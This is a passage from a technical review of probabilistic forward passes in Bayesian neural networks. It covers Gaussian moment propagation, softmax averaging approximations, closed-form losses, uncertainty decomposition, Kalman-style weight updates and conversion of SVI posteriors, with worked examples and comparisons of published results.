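| No scales | 6.46 | 27.3 | 1.36 | 4.06 |
| Streamlining | 6.39 | 25.7 | 1.35 | 2.83 |
| Streamlining with per-layer scales | 6.35 | 26.8 | 1.35 | 2.87 |

CVP's new normalisation rule matters more for ranking answers at low risk, and its other new rule, the exact activation moments, matters more for calibration. Removing all the scales raised ECE the most. With only one scale at the output, CVP's more accurate rules gave a worse AURC than the mean network's 6.39. Per-layer scales helped Streamlining only a little. CVP's advantage therefore depends on combining the more accurate rules with the per-layer scales.

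A possible reason is that moment matching lets errors in the variance reach the mean. If a layer's variance is too large, the next ReLU's output mean is too high, and the error passes to every later layer. A linearised pass avoids this because its mean does not depend on the variance. This fits a result from Li and colleagues, who compared linearisation with moment matching on four small image datasets, using diagonal Gaussian posteriors fitted around trained weights. Linearisation had the lower NLL on all four, for example 0.73 against 0.84 on a set of organ scans. Moment matching is the better approximation for one layer with correct inputs, but this advantage can disappear when the incoming variances are wrong.

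The fitted scales suggest that CVP's variances are often wrong. If the pass and the posterior were both accurate, every scale would be close to 1. Instead, the scale on the logits for BEiT-3 was above 100 on NLVR2 and below 0.1 on VQAv2. A scale of 100 makes the standard deviation ten times as large. So CVP's variances are best read as a fitted confidence signal, not a measurement of how much the output varies over the weights. Wieczorek and colleagues fitted and tested the scales on the same kind of data and left detecting unfamiliar inputs to future work. They tested only IVON posteriors, and only models that classify or choose an answer, not models that generate text.

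### Repeated passes along a generative flow

*Flowing with Confidence* applies a variance pass at every step of a flow-matching model. The network treats the current state as known and returns a mean velocity and its variance. The state moves along the mean velocity, and the variance is recorded but not added to the state, so uncertainty from earlier steps never enters later ones. A small extra network sets the weight variances for each input. On a two-dimensional checkerboard pattern, the ratio of late to early variance identified misplaced points with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.55, compared with 0.06 for random ranking and 0.60 for the spread of five dropout runs. On handwritten digits and crystal structures, scores computed without labels were about as good as random ranking. A classifier trained on labelled variance records did better, with 0.09 against 0.04 for digits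 and 0.06 against 0.03 for crystals. The paper gives the extra computation as 0.3% for digits and 8% for crystals, which is hard to reconcile with a variance rule that needs two extra matrix products in every layer. The variance record was more useful for editing crystals. Adding noise at the step where the variance peaked, then finishing the flow, produced 6 to 17 percentage points more successful edits than adding it at a random step.

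## Turning the output Gaussian into a prediction and a loss

The forward pass ends with a mean and a variance for each output. Prediction requires a probability distribution for the target, and training requires a score to maximise. Both have simple formulas in regression with Gaussian noise, but need a further approximation in classification.

### Regression with known noise

Suppose the target $y$ is the network's output $m$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$. Over the possible weights, $m$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. The noise is independent of the weights, so the two variances add:

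$$p(y\mid x)\approx\mathcal{N}(y\mid\mu,\;v+s^2).$$

Here $v$ is the epistemic part and $s^2$ the aleatoric part.

Training uses a different average. Stochastic variational inference maximises the expected log-likelihood, which is the average over $q(W)$ of the log probability of the targets, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q(W)$ from the prior. The average runs over every weight, but the likelihood depends on the weights only through the output. *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* uses this to replace the average over weights with one over outputs. For a single draw,

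$$\log\mathcal{N}(y\mid m,s^2)=-\tfrac12\left[\log 2\pi s^2+\frac{(y-m)^2}{s^2}\right].$$

Only the square is random, and its average is $(y-\mu)^2+v$. So

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(y\mid m)\right]=-\tfrac12\left[\log 2\pi s^2+\frac{(y-\mu)^2+v}{s^2}\right].$$

The small network's output has mean 0.824 and variance 0.316. For a target of 0.2, the squared error is 0.389. With a noise variance of 0.25, the expected log-likelihood is −½ × (0.452 + (0.389 + 0.316)/0.25) ≈ −1.637. The predictive distribution has variance 0.316 + 0.25 = 0.566, and its log density at the target is −0.978. The mean network predicts 1.0 with variance 0.25, which gives a log density of −1.506 at the target.

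The expected log-likelihood is always at or below the log predictive density, because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. Raising $v$ always lowers the expected log-likelihood, by $1/(2s^2)$ per unit, which is 2 here. It can raise the predictive density, though, if the squared error exceeds $v+s^2$. The training objective uses the expected log-likelihood, so its likelihood part always improves as the weight variances shrink, and only the divergence from the prior stops them from shrinking to zero.

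The expected log-likelihood formula depends only on the mean and variance of $m$, whatever the shape of its distribution, so the value −1.637 is exact for the small network, apart from rounding. The predictive density is approximate because the output isn't Gaussian. Jankowiak (2018) derived closed forms for the training objective and the predictive mean and variance in networks with a single hidden layer and piecewise polynomial activation functions, including the ReLU.

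### When the network predicts its own noise

Noise often varies with the input. The usual remedy is a second output, $\ell$, which is the logarithm of the noise variance. Both outputs are now uncertain. Let them have means $\mu_m$ and $\mu_\ell$, variances $\sigma_m^2$ and $\sigma_\ell^2$, and covariance $c$. If they are jointly Gaussian, the DVI paper's result is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(y\mid m,\ell)\right]=-\tfrac12\left[\log2\pi+\mu_\ell+\frac{\sigma_m^2+(\mu_m-c-y)^2}{e^{\mu_\ell-\sigma_\ell^2/2}}\right].$$

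The hard part of the derivation is the average of $e^{-\ell}(y-m)^2$. The factor $e^{-\ell}$ gives more weight to draws with low predicted noise. For Gaussians, this reweighting multiplies the average by $e^{-\mu_\ell+\sigma_\ell^2/2}$, shifts the mean of $m$ by $-c$, and leaves its variance unchanged. One intermediate line in the paper's derivation drops a factor of ½, but the final formula is right.

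The predictive distribution is again approximately Gaussian, with mean $\mu_m$ and variance

$$\sigma_m^2+e^{\mu_\ell+\sigma_\ell^2/2}.$$

Uncertainty about $\ell$ enters the two formulas with opposite signs. It lowers the effective noise in the loss, so the same error adds more to the loss, and it raises the noise in the prediction.

In the extended small network, the second output has variance 0.316 and covariance 0.127 with the first. With a fixed bias that brings its mean to log 0.25, this output can serve as $\ell$. For the same target of 0.2, the expected log-likelihood is −1.545 and the predictive variance is 0.609. A diagonal pass that sets $c$ to zero gives an expected log-likelihood of −1.878. Computing the covariance takes a single sum over the last hidden layer, using the formula for $\operatorname{cov}(a_i,a_j)$ given earlier, so there is little reason to drop it.

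In the DVI paper, predicting the noise improved the average test log-likelihood on all nine UCI regression datasets. It rose from −2.09 to −1.01 on the energy data and from −1.41 to −0.47 on the yacht data, but only from −2.82 to −2.80 on the power plant data. The paper also compared the Gaussian formula for the predictive distribution with a version that samples the two outputs. Their scores differed by at most 0.04 on eight datasets, but on the yacht data the formula scored −0.47 and sampling scored −0.55.

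When the network also predicts the noise level, the loss depends on averages of exponentials, so the shape of the output distribution matters. The same is true of likelihoods for skewed data, such as insurance claims.

### Averaging a softmax

A classifier outputs logits $a_1,\dots,a_K$, one per class, and the softmax turns them into probabilities, $p_k=e^{a_k}/\sum_i e^{a_i}$. The prediction is the average of these probabilities over the Gaussian distribution of the logits. This average has no closed form.

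Two classes are the easiest case, because the softmax depends only on the difference $d=a_1-a_2$ and equals the logistic sigmoid $s(d)$. Let $d$ have mean $\mu_d$ and variance $\sigma_d^2$. As with sigmoid activations, a rescaled $\Phi$ can stand in for the sigmoid, and $\Phi$ has an exact average. Since $\Phi(d)$ is the probability that an independent standard Gaussian $z$ falls below $d$, its average is the probability that $z-d$ is negative, which is $\Phi(\mu_d/\sqrt{1+\sigma_d^2})$. Rescaling as before and converting back to a sigmoid gives

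$$\mathbb{E}[s(d)]\approx s\!\left(\frac{\mu_d}{\sqrt{1+\pi\sigma_d^2/8}}\right).$$

This is the probit approximation. Li and colleagues use it for classification in Streamlining.

Another option in the DVI paper is a second-order Taylor expansion of the softmax around the mean logits. The next table compares the two approximations with the exact average for two logits with means 2 and 0. The left column gives the variance of the difference between the logits, so if they are independent and have equal variances, each has half of it.

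| Variance of $d$ | Exact | Probit approximation | Second-order expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.841 |
| 4 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.721 |
| 16 | 0.676 | 0.677 | 0.241 |

Variance pulls the probability towards one half. The sigmoid flattens at high values, so raising $d$ adds less probability than lowering it by the same amount removes. With two classes, variance never changes the preferred class, because the average probability is above one half whenever $\mu_d$ is positive. The probit approximation stays within 0.002 of the exact value. The expansion is accurate only for small variances, and at a variance of 16 it picks the wrong class.

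For more classes, *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) rewrites the softmax in terms of the sigmoids of all the pairwise differences, and then averages each sigmoid separately:

$$\mathbb{E}[p_k]\approx\left(2-K+\sum_{i\neq k}\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[s(a_k-a_i)]}\right)^{-1}.$$

The probit approximation estimates each average. The most complete version uses $\sigma_i^2+\sigma_k^2-2\operatorname{Cov}(a_i,a_k)$ as the variance of the difference between two logits. A faster version ignores the variance of every logit except $a_k$. For two independent logits with means 2 and 0 and variance 2 each, the faster version gives the first class a probability of 0.817, compared with the exact value of 0.775. With three or more classes, the results may not add up to 1, so a program should divide them by their sum.

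A third approach averages the numerator and denominator of the softmax separately. The average of $e^{a}$ is $e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$, so the probabilities are proportional to $e^{\mu_k+\sigma_k^2/2}$. If every logit has the same variance, the variance cancels and the result is the mean network's prediction, 0.881 in the example. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, avoid this by changing the network's output function. They apply $\Phi$ or the sigmoid to each logit and divide by the sum, then average the numerator and denominator separately as before. The result depends only on each logit's mean and variance, and the separate averaging is exact when the sum is the same in every draw.

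They tested this on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 whose logit Gaussians came from a Gaussian approximation to the last layer's weights. With $\Phi$, the closed form had an ECE of 1.14%, against 1.18% for 1,000 samples of the logits. With the sigmoid, the figures were 1.01% and 1.53%. The closed form approximates the same average that sampling estimates, so its lower ECE with the sigmoid must come from errors that happen to offset the model's miscalibration. Changing the output function also means training the network differently, so this approach doesn't help someone who already has a softmax classifier.

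Hobbhahn, Kristiadi and Hennig (2022) proposed the Laplace bridge, which converts the logit Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. According to Mucsányi and colleagues, the bridge performs far worse than sampling.

### Sampling only the outputs

The simplest solution is to draw logits from the output Gaussian, apply the softmax to each draw and average the results. The network runs only once, so the extra work is a few random numbers and exponentials per draw. Wieczorek and colleagues do this in CVP and call the overhead negligible. Mucsányi and colleagues measured about 7% extra time for 1,000 draws on a ResNet-50, and point out that the proportion is larger for the small models used on embedded devices.

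Sampling assumes nothing beyond the Gaussian, but its estimates are somewhat noisy. In the two-class example with variance 4, the standard error is about 0.025 with 100 draws and 0.008 with 1,000, while the probit approximation is off by less than 0.002. The probit approximation is the better choice when only a two-class probability is needed, and sampling is the safer default when there are many classes.

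### A loss for classification

The expected log-likelihood of the correct class $y$ is $\mu_y$ minus the average of $\log\sum_k e^{a_k}$, which again has no closed form. The DVI paper expands it to second order. Let $p$ be the softmax of the mean logits. For independent logits,

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p_y]\approx\log p_y-\tfrac12\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)\,\sigma_k^2 .$$

The alternative is a bound. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so

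$$\mathbb{E}[\log p_y]\ge\mu_y-\log\sum_k e^{\mu_k+\sigma_k^2/2}.$$

Thompson and colleagues train with a bound of this kind, and Jankowiak also derived approximate bounds for softmax classification. The training objective is a lower bound on the log probability of the data, and it remains one when part of it is replaced by a lower bound. With the second-order formula, it may not.

However, the bound can be very loose. In the two-class example with a variance of 2 for each logit and the first class correct, the exact expected log-likelihood is −0.356, the expansion gives −0.337 and the bound gives −1.127. When all the logits have the same variance $\sigma^2$, the bound equals the mean network's log-likelihood minus $\sigma^2/2$, no matter how confident the prediction is. In the expansion, the penalty nearly disappears for a confident prediction because $p_k(1-p_k)$ is close to zero for every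 class. Training with the bound should therefore push the logit variances down harder than is needed to fit the data.

Thompson and colleagues got mixed results on image classification. They trained several small output networks on top of a fixed, pretrained image network. On CIFAR-100, their Bayesian version, trained with the bound, had an ECE of 3.1%, compared with 5.6% for an ordinary network of the same shape and 7.9% for a DVI version. On CIFAR-10, their version and the ordinary network both had 2.5%, while the DVI version had 1.5%. The networks also differ in which layers have random weights, so these results do not isolate the effect of the loss.

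A third option is to sample the logits during training. The DVI paper reports that its expansions and light sampling of the outputs both worked well in preliminary experiments, but gives no classification scores.

### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

In regression, the variance already comes in two parts. In classification, the usual separation uses entropy, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, which is zero for a certain prediction and $\log 2\approx0.693$ for an even split between two classes. With $S$ weight draws that give probabilities $p^{(1)},\dots,p^{(S)}$ and average $\bar p$, it is

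$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1S\sum_s H(p^{(s)})}_{\text{softmax entropy}}+\underbrace{\text{remainder}}_{\text{mutual information}} .$$

Softmax entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, since it is high when each draw gives an uncertain prediction. Mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty, since it is high when the draws give confident but different predictions.

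Averaged probabilities alone cannot separate two inputs that both get an average probability of one half, even if their logits vary very differently across draws. Suppose that for the first input, every draw gives equal logits. The average softmax entropy is then 0.693 and the mutual information is 0. For the second, suppose the difference between the logits has mean 0 and variance 16. Most draws then clearly favour one class, so the average softmax entropy is 0.291 and the mutual information is 0.402.

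A single pass produces no samples to compare, so Klein and colleagues draw logits from the PFP's output means and variances, treating the classes as independent, and use these draws in the entropy formulas. With few draws, the estimated total entropy is too low on average, and with only one, the estimated mutual information is always zero.

The mutual information can also be estimated without sampling. When the variances are small, the penalty in the second-order loss, $\tfrac12\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)\sigma_k^2$, approximates it. For two logits with equal means whose difference has variance 1, the penalty is 0.125 and the true mutual information is 0.094. At variance 16 the penalty is 2, but the mutual information for two classes is at most 0.693. Mucsányi and colleagues fit a Dirichlet distribution, whose entropy terms both have closed forms, to the approximate mean and variance of the class probabilities.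 In their ImageNet test with the sigmoid, mutual information from the Dirichlet detected mildly corrupted images with an AUROC of 63.9%, compared with 63.2% for the best score computed from samples.

Klein and colleagues suggest that devices with little computing power could use the logit variances directly. This is a cruder signal, because a shift shared by all the logits adds to their variances without changing the softmax output, and a variance of 1 hardly matters when one class's logit leads by 20.

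### The Dirty-MNIST result

Klein and colleagues compared the PFP with sampled weights on Dirty-MNIST. The network trains on ordinary handwritten digits and on ambiguous ones that lie between two digits. The test set adds photographs of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. A good method should give the ambiguous digits high softmax entropy and the clothing high mutual information.

Both methods did this for most images, but sampling the weights separated the two kinds of uncertainty more cleanly, and the PFP sometimes gave an image high values of both. Klein and colleagues judge the separation good enough for practical use. They show it in plots of the two measures for all the images but give no score for it.

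A Gaussian can cause this blurring. Suppose an unfamiliar image makes half of the weight draws produce logits (10, 0) and the other half (0, 10). Each draw gives an almost certain prediction, so nearly all the uncertainty is epistemic. The logits each have mean 5 and variance 25, with covariance −25. A Gaussian with these moments puts much of its probability between the two peaks, where the logits are closer together and the predictions are less certain.

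| Distribution of the logits | Softmax entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Two peaks (the truth) | 0.000 | 0.693 |
| Gaussian with the right covariance | 0.128 | 0.565 |
| Gaussian with independent logits | 0.178 | 0.515 |

The total is 0.693 in every row, but using the Gaussian moves part of it from disagreement to data noise, and dropping the covariance moves even more.

Dropping a positive covariance causes the opposite error. Suppose an ambiguous digit gives two logits that each have variance 8 but are equal in every draw. The probabilities are always one half, so the mutual information is 0. Treating the logits as independent gives their difference a variance of 16, which leads to a mutual information of 0.402 and a softmax entropy of only 0.291. Mucsányi and colleagues also list the lack of correlations between classes as a limitation of their closed forms.

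Computing the covariances between logits removes part of this error with little extra work. Ten classes have only 45 such covariances, and each takes one sum over the last hidden layer. Drawing correlated logits then requires a Cholesky factorisation, which is used to turn independent random numbers into correlated ones and takes time that grows with the cube of the number of classes. This restores the correlation caused by classes sharing the same uncertain activations, but not the effect of correlations among those activations, and the output is still a Gaussian with a single peak.

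## Obtaining weight distributions that suit the pass

Every calculation so far has started from fitted weight means and variances. The fitting method matters because weight distributions that predict well under sampling can predict badly under the pass, and vice versa. There are three ways to obtain them: training through the pass by gradient descent, updating the weights in closed form after each example, or training with sampled weights and converting the result.

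### Training through the pass

Here the pass itself supplies the loss. The output means and variances give the expected log-likelihood of the targets, as described in the previous section. The rest of the objective is a penalty for moving away from the prior, and it has an exact formula. If the prior for every weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, a weight with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ contributes

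$$\mathrm{KL}=\tfrac12\left[\frac{\mu^2+\sigma^2}{\tau^2}-1+\log\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2}\right].$$

The loss is the sum of these penalties minus the expected log-likelihood. Every step from the weights to the loss is a differentiable formula, so a standard library can compute the gradient with respect to each $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and an ordinary optimiser can use it to minimise the loss. Roth and the DVI paper both train this way.

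For an output weight in a regression network with noise variance $s^2$, the likelihood and the penalty balance when the weight's variance satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{\tau^2}+\frac{1}{s^2}\sum_n\mathbb{E}[h_n^2],$$

where $h_n$ is the activation that the weight multiplies in training example $n$. In the small network, the first hidden unit has $\mathbb{E}[h^2]\approx1.2$. With 100 examples like that one, a noise variance of 0.25 and a prior variance of 1, the weight's variance settles at about 0.002. A weight on a unit that is off for every training example keeps its prior variance of 1.

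Unlike in stochastic variational inference, the gradient contains no sampling noise. For the same small network with a target of 0.2, the gradient of the expected log-likelihood with respect to the mean of the first output weight is −3.28. An estimate from a single weight draw has a standard deviation of about 3.5 and has the wrong sign roughly one time in eight. Averaging ten draws still leaves a standard deviation of 1.1.

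Hernández-Lobato and Adams blame this noise for the poor results of sampled variational inference in their tests. After 40 passes over the training data, the method had a larger prediction error than ordinary backpropagation on all ten regression datasets. On the yacht data, its error was 6.89, compared with 1.18 for backpropagation. Sampling noise mostly slows training, though. When Wagner and colleagues ran SVI for 5,000 passes on the yacht data, with a network of the same size, the error fell to 1.16.

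Training through the pass removes the sampling noise but introduces a bias in networks with more than one hidden layer, because there the pass only approximates the expected log-likelihood. Training therefore optimises a slightly wrong objective. The bias matters least when the same pass will also make the predictions.

Direct training works well for networks with one or two hidden layers, particularly in regression, but is harder for deeper networks. Klein and colleagues found it highly sensitive to hyperparameters, and it failed badly on a ResNet-18 in their experiments, described below.

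### Updating the weights in closed form

Three methods apply Bayes' rule to one example at a time. Each runs the forward pass, compares the predicted output with the target, and computes new Gaussian means and variances for the weights, which become the prior for the next example. There is no learning rate to tune, because the current weight variances determine how far each weight moves.

Kalman Bayesian networks, from Wagner and colleagues, and tractable approximate Gaussian inference (TAGI), from Goulet and colleagues, use the same basic update. Suppose that $s$ and $t$ are jointly Gaussian, and that new information changes the mean and variance of $t$. Then the mean and variance of $s$ change to

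$$\mu_s^{+}=\mu_s+J\,(\mu_t^{+}-\mu_t),\qquad \sigma_s^{2+}=\sigma_s^2+J^2(\sigma_t^{2+}-\sigma_t^2),\qquad J=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,t)}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

The plus sign marks updated values. The method starts at the output, where the target is known, and applies the rule backwards through the network.

For the small network, the target is 0.2 and the noise variance is 0.25. The pass gives an output mean of 0.824 and variance of 0.316, so the predicted variance of the target is $0.316+0.25=0.566$. The output's covariance with the target is 0.316, which gives $J=0.316/0.566\approx0.558$. The estimate of the noise-free output moves 0.558 of the way to the target, from 0.824 to 0.476.

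The next step divides this change of −0.348 among the output weights and the hidden activations. The first activation has a covariance of 0.195 with the output, so $J\approx0.619$ and the activation's mean falls from 1.002 to 0.786. The first output weight has a covariance of 0.04 × 1.002 with the output, so $J\approx0.127$ and the weight's mean falls from 1 to 0.956.

Going back through the ReLU requires the covariance between a unit's pre-activation and its activation, which is $\sigma^2\Phi(\alpha)$. For the first unit, $J$ is about 1.01, and the pre-activation falls from 1 to 0.782. Each input weight receives a share of this change proportional to its variance times its input, which gives shares of 0.2 and 0.4 for inputs of 1 and 2.

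| Weight | Old mean | New mean | Old variance | New variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to hidden unit 1 | 0.500 | 0.456 | 0.040 | 0.037 |
| Input 2 to hidden unit 1 | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| Input 1 to hidden unit 2 | −0.500 | −0.478 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| Input 2 to hidden unit 2 | 0.250 | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.037 |
| Hidden unit 1 to output | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.040 | 0.037 |
| Hidden unit 2 to output | −1.000 | −1.008 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

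With the new weights, the pass predicts about 0.52 for the same input. This is slightly above 0.476, partly because the update treats each layer's quantities as jointly Gaussian when they are not.

The example uses the exact ReLU moments, as Wagner and colleagues do, whereas Goulet and colleagues linearise the activation functions. They also keep only a variance for each weight, not the correlations between a unit's weights that Wagner and colleagues track, so their computation per example grows in proportion to the number of weights.

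Probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), from Hernández-Lobato and Adams, gets its update from gradients. Let $Z$ be the probability density that the pass assigns to the target. For a weight with mean $m$ and variance $v$, let $g_m$ and $g_v$ be the derivatives of $\log Z$ with respect to $m$ and $v$. The weight's mean and variance change to

$$m^{+}=m+v\,g_m,\qquad v^{+}=v+v^2\,(2g_v-g_m^2).$$

If $Z$ were exact, these would be the exact mean and variance of that weight after seeing the example. For the first output weight above, the rule gives a mean of 0.951 and a variance of 0.0366, close to the Kalman values of 0.956 and 0.0372. They differ slightly because PBP also takes into account that a smaller weight passes on less uncertainty from the hidden unit. Since $Z$ is approximate, the rule occasionally gives a negative variance, and PBP then undoes the update for that weight.

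All three methods make the weight variances too small when they process the same data repeatedly. Bayes' rule treats each repeated example as new evidence, so ten passes over a dataset count as ten times as much data. Wagner and colleagues saw this on the concrete strength data, where going from one pass to ten reduced the prediction error from 8.40 to 5.70 but raised the NLL from 3.68 to 8.43. Hernández-Lobato and Adams also warn of the problem and limit PBP to fewer than 100 passes. Goulet and colleagues stop when the likelihood of a validation set peaks.

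A single pass avoids this but usually fits less well. On all nine regression datasets that Wagner and colleagues tried, the Kalman method with one pass had a higher NLL than PBP with 40 passes. But it was the fastest method on every dataset, and took about 1.7 milliseconds per example on a laptop processor without a GPU.

Its strength is learning from a stream of data. On a problem with two classes shaped like interlocking crescents, a network with two hidden layers of ten units reached 88% accuracy after 50 examples and 99.9% after 1,350. Wagner and colleagues then rotated the crescents by 20 degrees at a time and trained the network on only 100 new points after each rotation. The decision boundary followed the data without retraining on old examples.

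PBP had a higher test log-likelihood than sampled variational inference on eight of the ten datasets and about the same on the other two. Hernández-Lobato and Adams also tested whether its weight variances were informative by repeatedly adding the training example whose prediction was most uncertain. After nine additions on the yacht data, the error was 4.06, compared with 5.39 when the examples were chosen at random. Choosing by uncertainty instead of at random reduced the error by a similar amount, from 4.64 to 3.21, for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a much slower sampling method that they used as the reference.

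TAGI has the best result on images. With two hidden layers of 800 units, it misclassified 1.5% of handwritten digits, about the same as the 1.6% that Goulet and colleagues cite for backpropagation on the same architecture. It needed about 15 passes over the data to reach that error, which was 3.1% after one pass. On a small one-dimensional problem, however, its predicted uncertainty did not widen properly away from the training data, whereas that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did. Goulet and colleagues attribute this to TAGI's single-peaked posterior.

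These methods are the natural choice when data arrive one example at a time and the model must stay up to date. All the published tests described here use small, fully connected networks. Wagner and colleagues leave convolutions to future work, and softmax outputs need a workaround. TAGI, for instance, replaces the softmax with a tree of yes-or-no decisions.

### Training with samples, then converting

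For larger networks, Klein and colleagues train with SVI and transfer the result to the PFP. Their pipeline has four stages.

1. **Fit the weights with SVI.** The penalty for departing from the prior starts at zero and grows linearly over training to a maximum weight of 0.25. This makes training more stable and less dependent on the starting values. The two smaller networks train for 1,000 epochs (passes over the data). For ResNet-18 on colour photographs, Klein and colleagues first train an ordinary network for 400 epochs and use its weights as the initial means.
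2. **Copy the means and variances into the PFP.** The only conversion needed is from log-variances to variances.
3. **Multiply all the weight variances by one number.** Klein and colleagues choose this number by how well the network then detects OOD inputs.
4. **Fine-tune briefly through the pass.** This uses the closed-form loss, with a hyperparameter search for the weight of the prior penalty and for a variance regularisation term. Training stops when the quality of the uncertainty estimates stops improving, because longer runs often improved either accuracy or uncertainty at the expense of the other.

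The paper writes the penalty in the SVI objective as the divergence from the posterior, but it should be the divergence from the prior because the posterior is intractable.

The table gives classification accuracy, then AUROC for OOD detection, both in percent. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small fully connected network with hidden layers of 100 units. The OOD data is Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) for Dirty-MNIST, and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) for the two photograph datasets.

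| Network and data | SVI | Direct PFP training | Converted (variance scale) | Fine-tuned (epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, Dirty-MNIST | 96.30 / 81.2 | 97.71 / 85.4 | 96.30 / 85.8 (0.3) | 97.08 / 90.4 (6) |
| LeNet-5, Dirty-MNIST | 98.70 / 98.6 | 97.64 / 80.5 | 98.90 / 96.6 (0.4) | 98.54 / 98.5 (50) |
| ResNet-18, Dirty-MNIST | 99.37 / 99.4 | 98.72 / 85.1 | 99.22 / 94.0 (0.6) | 99.30 / 94.0 (1) |
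| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.52 / 89.2 | 73.72 / 73.0 | 91.50 / 94.1 (0.4) | 91.20 / 95.9 (10) |
| ResNet-18, CINIC-10 | 81.49 / 86.2 | 32.29 / 51.5 | 62.65 / 75.7 (0.45) | 63.86 / 78.3 (10) |

Direct training beat SVI on both measures on the smallest network, but it fell further behind as the networks and data became harder, and its OOD detection on CINIC-10 was close to chance. Part of the gap may come from the SVI version of ResNet-18 starting with pretrained weights for the photograph datasets and having a long hyperparameter search, including 110 trials for CIFAR-10. Klein and colleagues do not say whether the direct runs had the same advantages.

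Conversion kept accuracy within 0.2 points of SVI in every case except CINIC-10, where it lost 19 points and fine-tuning recovered only 1.2 of them. Results for OOD detection were mixed. On Dirty-MNIST with ResNet-18, AUROC fell from 99.4% to 94.0%, so the converted network ranked ten times as many pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10, the converted network beat SVI by almost five points, and fine-tuning added 1.8 more but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

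Conversion is the practical choice for deeper convolutional networks or when an SVI posterior already exists. The CINIC-10 result is a reason to compare the converted network's accuracy with the sampled network's before using the converted one.

### What the variance scale hides

The gains in OOD detection are hard to interpret because of how Klein and colleagues chose the variance scale. They call this choice a heuristic calibration based on OOD detection, and the only unfamiliar datasets they name are Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. The AUROC figures in the table come from the same two datasets. If they tuned the scale on these datasets, the figures overstate how well the converted networks would detect unfamiliar inputs in real use, where those inputs are not available for tuning.

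The SVI networks also had no such adjustment. Multiplying their weight variances by 0.4 might have improved their AUROC as well, so without that control the table cannot show that the PFP detects unfamiliar inputs better than sampling. It would be safer to choose the scale by NLL on held-out data similar to the training data, as CVP does for its per-layer scales, and to do the same for the sampled network.

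The fitted scales shrink the transferred variances to between 30% and 60% of their SVI values. This changes the predictions as well as their uncertainties. In the small network, multiplying the weight variances by 0.4 reduces the output variance from 0.316 to 0.125 and moves the output mean from 0.824 to 0.887. A scale of zero would give an output mean of 1.0, the same as the mean network. A smaller scale therefore makes the pass behave more like an ordinary network, which may help to preserve accuracy.

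The reason for the shrinkage is unclear. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis with an earlier form of the pipeline, suggests that it compensates for errors at the non-linear functions, where the pass keeps only a mean and a variance. But if so, deeper networks should need more correction. The MLP needed the most shrinkage, and the paper describes it as having a single hidden layer, in which case the mean and variance of every logit are exact. (The paper's timing profile lists three dense layers, which would mean two hidden layers, but the errors should still be small.)

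The Gaussian shape of the logits does not obviously explain it either. In an artificial example with high epistemic uncertainty, Klein found that a Gaussian approximation reduced the mutual information from 0.109 to 0.061. Correcting that would require larger variances. Treating the logits as independent is a more plausible explanation, because it overstates the variance of the difference between two positively correlated logits.

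The scale may also correct the SVI posterior itself. On the MLP and on CIFAR-10, the scaled pass detected unfamiliar inputs better than the SVI network it was meant to imitate, so the scale did more than undo conversion errors. But the SVI variances were probably already small. Multiplying the prior penalty by 0.25 gives a network weight that the data determine well only about a quarter of the variance it would have under the full penalty, provided that the loss counts the whole training set. For the MLP and LeNet-5, the scale then reduced the variances further, to roughly a tenth of what the full penalty would give. Such variances are better treated as tuned settings than as measures of the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data.

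### How training can hide errors in the pass

A network trained through the pass may predict well even if the pass computes the wrong variances. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* quotes a related point from Frey and Hinton (1999), that learning can improve a bound on the log-likelihood even when the distribution over the hidden states is wrong. Their bound remains valid because variational learning allows any distribution over the hidden states. A probabilistic forward pass, however, can compute the expected log-likelihood itself incorrectly, and then the training objective may not be a bound.

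The earlier toy example from the 2026 paper uses a program that computes the variance of $aZ$ as $2a$ instead of $a^2$, where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian. Working through several target variances shows that the hidden error can be positive or negative.

| Variance in the data | $a$ trained with the wrong rule | True variance with that $a$ | $a$ trained with sampling | Wrong rule's variance with that $a$ |
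|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 3 | 6 |

A network trained with the wrong rule always reproduces the variance in the data under that rule, so a test that uses the same rule finds no error. Samples from the trained model have a variance that is a quarter of the correct value in the first row and more than twice the correct value in the last. The two right-hand columns are for converting a network trained with sampling. The error is visible immediately there, but no single scale corrects both rows, because the first needs a scale of 0.5 and the last needs 1.5.

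Goulet and colleagues found a similar effect in a real network. TAGI learns well with a diagonal covariance between units, but this does not show that the pass propagates uncertainty correctly. When they trained networks on the function $x^3$, then treated the weights as known and made the input uncertain, the diagonal pass gave the wrong output uncertainty. Keeping the full covariance gave nearly the right answer.

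Monte Carlo sampling from the trained distribution provides a simple check on the pass. If the two methods give different means and variances, the weights are suitable only for the pass they were trained with. The predictions may still be good, and held-out likelihood scores them fairly on data like the training data. On unfamiliar inputs, though, errors that cancelled during training may no longer cancel.

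## What the Gaussian assumption costs, and how to measure it

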